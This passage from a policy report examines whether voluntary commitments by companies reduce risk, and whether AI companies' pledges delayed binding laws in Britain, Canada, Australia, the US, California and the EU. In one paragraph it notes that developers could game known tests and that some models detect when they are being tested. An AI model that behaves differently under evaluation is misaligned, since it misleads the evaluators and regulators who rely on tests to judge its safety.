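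| Nuclear operators' institute | Not the main tool | Inspections by the institute | Regulator could close plants | Lower accident risk | Case study |
| Hate-speech code | Yes, but low | Repeated tests by outsiders | Threat of laws | Large rise in removals, then a partial fall | Before and after |
| Disinformation code before 2025 | No | Mostly company reports | Threat of a law | Unclear | Company reports |
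| Facial-recognition guidance | No | None | None | Unknown | None |

The most convincing evidence is that voluntary codes work better under a credible threat of regulation. Car technology improved faster once a law was coming, a regulator backed the nuclear institute, and Maxwell and colleagues found the same pattern in toxic releases. There is less reason to think that a numerical target is enough by itself, since the carmakers had a very clear one and still missed it, although the target made their failure impossible to hide.

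Every case with a known result had outside measurement, but that is partly because we can't detect a change that nobody measured. The disinformation code may have done some good that the data didn't capture. Public emissions data also didn't lead chemical companies in Responsible Care to cut pollution faster than their competitors.

Sanctions for members are the hardest feature to judge because voluntary programmes rarely use them. Antitrust law can limit how far competitors may punish one another, as King and Lenox point out, and a trade association that expels a large member loses that member's fees. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to detect a breach.

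Only the Responsible Care studies compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar companies that didn't, so they are the best guide to whether joining changes conduct. Their results are also among the most discouraging. Reynaert's study is strong evidence too, but it concerns a law rather than a voluntary code. The more encouraging figures on cars and hate speech come from before-and-after comparisons, which would have made Responsible Care look like a success too.

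### Where AI differs

AI has no equivalent of the grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre used to measure car emissions. A developer can report how a model scored on a test of hacking ability, but the public has no accepted unit for measuring how much danger remains after the company adds safeguards. A target such as "reduce severe risk by 25%" would mean very little at present. Promises about how long outside testers get with a model, or how quickly a company reports an incident, are easier to express in numbers.

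Researchers also know less about AI companies that sign no commitments. King and Lenox could study non-members only because the law made every large plant report its emissions. Compulsory incident reports from all large AI developers could eventually serve the same purpose, provided that the definition of an incident isn't too narrow. Even then, the worst outcomes would be too rare for researchers to compare rates, as they could with accidents at chemical plants.

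Long deadlines are much less useful for AI because the technology develops so quickly. It took ten years to establish that the carmakers had missed their target, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time.

AI resembles nuclear power more than chemicals in one respect, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems. A small group is easier to watch, and its members have reason to fear that one company's accident will bring regulation on all of them. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator that closed a plant for repairs was unlikely to lose its customers to a less careful one. AI developers have no such protection, and no American regulator has the routine power to shut down unsafe AI systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors.

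The most useful warning is probably that carmakers gamed laboratory tests. AI developers could game known tests too, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Measuring emissions on the road exposed the difference between a car's official rating and its real performance. The nearest equivalent for AI is monitoring what models do for real customers, which requires access to records that companies mostly keep private.

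## Did voluntary commitments delay binding AI rules?

No government or legislator in the main cases plainly gave a voluntary commitment as the reason for dropping or postponing a binding AI rule. Commitments may have reduced some of the pressure on legislators in Britain, Australia and Washington, but elections, party disagreements and fear of losing investment explain most of the delays better. California legislators took the safety frameworks that companies had published voluntarily and made them compulsory.

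### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence of delay would be a minister or legislator stopping a bill and saying that companies' promises had made it unnecessary. A company telling legislators that its promises should excuse it from a law is weaker evidence, because it shows what the company wanted but not whether the lobbying worked. A slow legislative timetable is weaker still, because countries differ in many ways besides their pledges that could affect how quickly they pass laws.

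Politicians may not admit, or even notice, that a pledge made them less eager to legislate, so their failure to cite it as a reason doesn't prove that it had no effect. But a bill failing after a pledge is also little evidence that the pledge caused the failure. Governments tend to seek pledges when the public is worried about AI, which is also when legislators write bills, and most bills fail.

In the table, "shown" means that the record links the commitment to the outcome. "Plausible" means that some evidence supports a link but another explanation fits at least as well, and "unsupported" means that there is little evidence beyond the order of events.

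| Case | What happened to binding rules | Did the commitment delay them? | Did it speed them up or keep them on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, summit promises | Bill promised in 2024, still no timetable | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Canada, 2023 code | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Australia, 2024 standard | Government set mandatory guardrails aside in December 2025 | Plausible | Unsupported |
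| US, 2023 commitments | Executive order in October 2023, repealed in January 2025 | Unsupported | Plausible |
| US, 2026 accord | One bill blocked the same day, three proposals pending | Plausible | Unsupported so far |
| California, company frameworks | Law signed in September 2025 | Unsupported | Copying shown, extra speed plausible |
| EU, general-purpose models | Duties took effect on time | Unsupported | Plausible |
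| EU, high-risk systems | Duties postponed by 12 to 16 months | Unsupported | Unsupported |

### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but named no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreement on testing models, one of the summit promises, was working, and that a bill the next year would make such agreements legally binding.

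In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the British AI bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That same month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could write a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. A working group was supposed to settle the copyright dispute in 2023 but had ended without doing so. The failure of that voluntary process may therefore have helped delay the bill, since a code that both sides accepted would have left Parliament with one less dispute to resolve.

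Pressure for legislation grew again in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called British law on AI "patchy and confused" and urged the government to introduce a dedicated bill, create a new regulator and ban the most dangerous uses. Most of its examples concerned privacy and discrimination, such as prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. The summit frameworks deal with severe risks from the most capable models, so they were not a substitute for the law the committee wanted.

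More than 70 MPs and peers also asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. The government called this the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. That disagreement would delay a bill whatever companies had promised.

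The government replied to the committee on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree on these principles, the "Manchester Compact", at their summit in November 2027. If a bill waits for the summit, it will come more than three years after the original promise. Burnham acknowledged that AI might develop too fast for safeguards to wait until then. A cyber security bill already before Parliament would let ministers add some requirements, but Burnham accepted that it did not fully deal with AI.

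This is a clear case of a government putting a non-binding agreement ahead of a law. But the agreement would be between governments, whereas the White House and the Seoul summit produced voluntary commitments from companies. The link between company promises and the delay is less direct. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models with developers' consent, which gives ministers less reason to hurry. Business Quarter reports that Burnham discussed the plan with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis the weekend before announcing it. Within days of the announcement, four developers signed a new set of British principles. None of this shows that the promises delayed the bill, and the reported wish to align with Washington is a better-supported explanation.

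### Canada's bill and its bridge

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. In September 2023, it issued a voluntary code for generative AI, which it presented as a code companies could follow until the Act's rules took effect. Two months later, the industry minister sent the parliamentary committee amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems, which the original bill had not addressed separately. This suggests that the government did not see the code as a replacement for the law.

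The bill moved slowly for other reasons. Critics complained that the government had consulted too few people and left most of the important details to later regulations. The committee also had to work through the privacy half of the bill, and was still doing so in 2024. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which killed every government bill that had not passed.

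Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister after the April 2025 election, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. He cited economic growth and did not argue that the voluntary code had worked. There is no sign that the code made the slow committee work easier to tolerate, though a defender of the delay theory could argue that it did.

### Australia's two sets of guardrails

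In September 2024 the Australian government published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing AI systems and keeping records. On the same day it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. The first nine were essentially the same on both lists. The tenth voluntary guardrail asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect, while the mandatory one would have required them to prove compliance through a formal assessment. The industry minister, Ed Husic, wanted businesses to start on the voluntary version while the government worked on the law.

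Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until officials had identified where existing law fell short. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort. In October the government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance. In December, in its National AI Plan, it set aside the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws, supported by a new AI safety institute.

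Australia is the clearest case of a voluntary standard outlasting its mandatory counterpart. Having guidance already in use probably made it easier for ministers to drop the mandatory version without appearing to do nothing. But the Productivity Commission's argument about costs and existing law did not depend on the standard. No companies had signed the standard, so ministers had no industry promise to accept in exchange for dropping the law.

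### An American order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first seven companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including how they protected its weights and what red-teaming had found. The voluntary commitments had already covered both weight security and red-teaming. The order did not require companies to fix the problems they found.

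The White House was already preparing the order when it announced the commitments, so the commitments didn't cause it. They may have made the order easier to write, because the companies had just agreed to do much of what it would require them to report. The commitments seem unlikely to have delayed the order, since it followed so quickly.

Congress did far less. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate group urged committees to write AI bills, but few advanced. Axios (2024) reported that Senator Ted Cruz was among a few Republicans who kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. One would have given a statutory basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. The industry supported these bills, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

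President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A statute would have been much harder to undo. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform, arguing in it that the order hindered innovation, so the companies' commitments were not the reason. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not completed it before the repeal.

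### The bill blocked on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill to regulate the same kind of companies. One Republican senator objected, which blocked the bill. The details don't support the idea that the accord delayed a law, although the timing strongly suggests it.

Warner's bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents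 within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual stages but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He spoke of competition with China and warned against legislating hastily or without involving both parties. His reported reasons did not include the accord, whose text the White House released only later that day.

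Cruz could have known that an accord was coming, but he had already explained the delay differently. At 4:43 that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that his negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz told them he was frustrated and said, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill."

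Those talks had been in trouble for weeks. On 10 September, sources described the bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were writing with the Republican leader, John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Within a day or so, the negotiators were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

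*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut" by 16 September. That same day, Senator Rand Paul blocked an AI "kill switch" bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). AI safety legislation was therefore already stalled in the Senate two weeks before the accord existed.

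The House offers better evidence for the delay theory. After lunch with Trump and the executives, Speaker Mike Johnson pushed back against calls for regulation and did not commit to any legislation. Roll Call notes that instead of describing a future law, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. No other leading legislator in these cases came as close to offering a pledge in place of a law. But Johnson also had another explanation, telling reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

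Some senators did not see voluntary measures as a reason to delay binding rules. Andy Kim mentioned companies' steps to reduce the risks while speaking in favour of Warner's bill. Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought the industry's self-imposed rules could help start the process of regulation. Brian Schatz, who sponsored the bill with Warner, doubted that companies about to sell shares to the public would regulate themselves at the expense of profit.

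The accord may also have done little to delay a federal law, because Trump might have resisted one anyway. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation but adds that the president continued to oppose such legislation. The accord could still cause delay later, for example if members of the next Congress argue for waiting for the first audits before legislating. For now, the grade of "plausible" rests mostly on Johnson's remarks.

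The accord does not seem to have reduced pressure in Congress for binding rules. Two days after the objection, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, so they evidently still saw regulation as a threat.

By 4 December three major federal proposals were pending, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies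 and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others. It is still a discussion draft, though it has one Republican backer. None of the three is law, and legislators risk little by proposing a bill, but the number and strength of these proposals don't suggest that legislators were satisfied with the accord.

### The campaign to override state laws

Congress has not passed binding rules on advanced AI, but some states have, so the most direct way to delay regulation in the United States is to override state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Andrews describes a compromise between Cruz and another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, such as those on children's online safety. Blackburn then backed out, and the Senate voted 99 to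 1 to remove the moratorium. The Republicans who had opposed it were worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup (2025).

President Trump tried another approach that December, with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sen. Schatz's office announced a bill to repeal the order. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed in June 2026 to override some state laws for three years, but none of the three proposals pending in December would override stronger state laws. Trahan seems to have moved away from overriding the states while companies were making new promises.

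Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws mostly cite conflicting state rules and competition with China. But in a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. That August, it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

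These proposals are the best evidence that a developer tried to use voluntary commitments to avoid binding rules. The second failed when Newsom signed SB 53 the following month with no exemption for companies that have signed the code or a testing agreement. The first has not become federal law. OpenAI's argument was not entirely self-serving, since making a company prove twice that it meets a demanding standard adds little safety. But a CAISI agreement does not oblige a company to act on test results, so treating it as equivalent to a law would have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary commitment.

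### Europe's postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first White House commitments. The Act itself called for a code on general-purpose models, so the code can't have delayed the law's passage. For a few weeks in 2025, however, it looked possible that the code would delay when companies had to obey the law.

The code was late. In June 2025 the trade group CCIA Europe called for a pause in the Act, partly because important pieces of the rules were still missing close to the deadline. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect as planned after it published the code. Finishing the code removed one of the best arguments for a pause, so it probably helped keep that part of the law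 on time. Legislators had written the extra year before fines began into the original Act, so it was not a concession to industry in 2025.

The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or credit scoring. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

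The Commission mainly attributed the delay to the technical standards companies needed, which were not ready. European standards bodies were writing them in a process separate from the code. The general-purpose code does not cover how to build a hiring system, so a company could hardly have used it as a reason to postpone those rules. Companies had made some voluntary promises on high-risk AI. Under the Commission's AI Pact of September 2024, more than 100 agreed to prepare early for the Act, partly by identifying their high-risk systems. If those promises had worked well, they would have been a reason to keep the original dates.

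The Act's rules for general-purpose models had a detailed compliance guide and arrived on time, while its rules for high-risk systems had no finished guide and were late. The guide may have helped, but this is only one law. The number of companies affected also matters, since a dozen or so large developers can prepare for a new law more easily than thousands of employers and banks.

### What else held laws up

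Elections had the most visible effect on binding AI rules. Trudeau's resignation ended the Canadian bill, Trump's victory ended the Biden order, and senators ran out of time to legislate before the midterms. In Australia, an election replaced the minister who had championed the mandatory guardrails. These events would have had much the same effect if no company had signed a voluntary commitment.

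American pressure is the leading explanation for the delay in Britain and a plausible one in the EU. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Trump later threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. EU officials said they were not changing their laws under pressure from Washington, and they had domestic reasons for the postponement too. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president whose 2024 competitiveness report had influenced the Commission's plans, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

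Lobbying is harder to separate from pledges, because the same companies do both. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million. The fund later campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. A year later, Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI. If a company thought pledges were enough to prevent regulation, it would have less reason to pay for campaigns against the legislators who write regulation.

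The timing of legislation gives little support to the theory that voluntary commitments delayed binding rules. South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect in January 2026. Britain, which co-hosted the summit, still has no bill. California, home to most of the companies that made the White House commitments, legislated before Congress did. Places with much the same pledges have moved at very different speeds, so local politics must account for most of the difference. A fairer test would include similar countries without any pledges, but these are hard to find because the largest developers' pledges cover models they sell around the world.

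### Laws that copied the promises

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. But not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, they wrote, so reporting had to be mandatory. The legislators thus used the voluntary practice to argue that a binding rule was feasible and, because some companies had fallen short, necessary.

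It is less certain that California acted sooner as a result. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required developers to write safety protocols and to be able to shut down their models completely. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether companies used them in risky settings. He did not argue that the companies' promises made it unnecessary. SB 53 became law exactly a year later. Anthropic had endorsed it, partly because it would formalise practices that leading developers already followed. Such support makes a bill easier to sign, so the voluntary frameworks probably sped up the second attempt.

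Federal bills have also drawn on, or at least resemble, what companies were already doing. Warner's proposal would have made the voluntary preview of up to 30 days compulsory and extended it to 45 days. The first subtitle of the Trahan and Obernolte draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), deals with CAISI, whose testing depends on agreements with companies. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match this, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, proposed by December, would place government evaluators inside companies. Its drafters may not have copied the promise, since inspectors work inside other industries too.

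Voluntary commitments can also copy existing laws. Lau and colleagues report that in early September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. The White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors, came about three weeks later.

Legislators who start from voluntary commitments save time, but they may also adopt the same standards. Companies more readily support a law that requires what they already do, and their support helps most when a bill requires little more than that. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. SB 53, the version that Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed, requires no audits.
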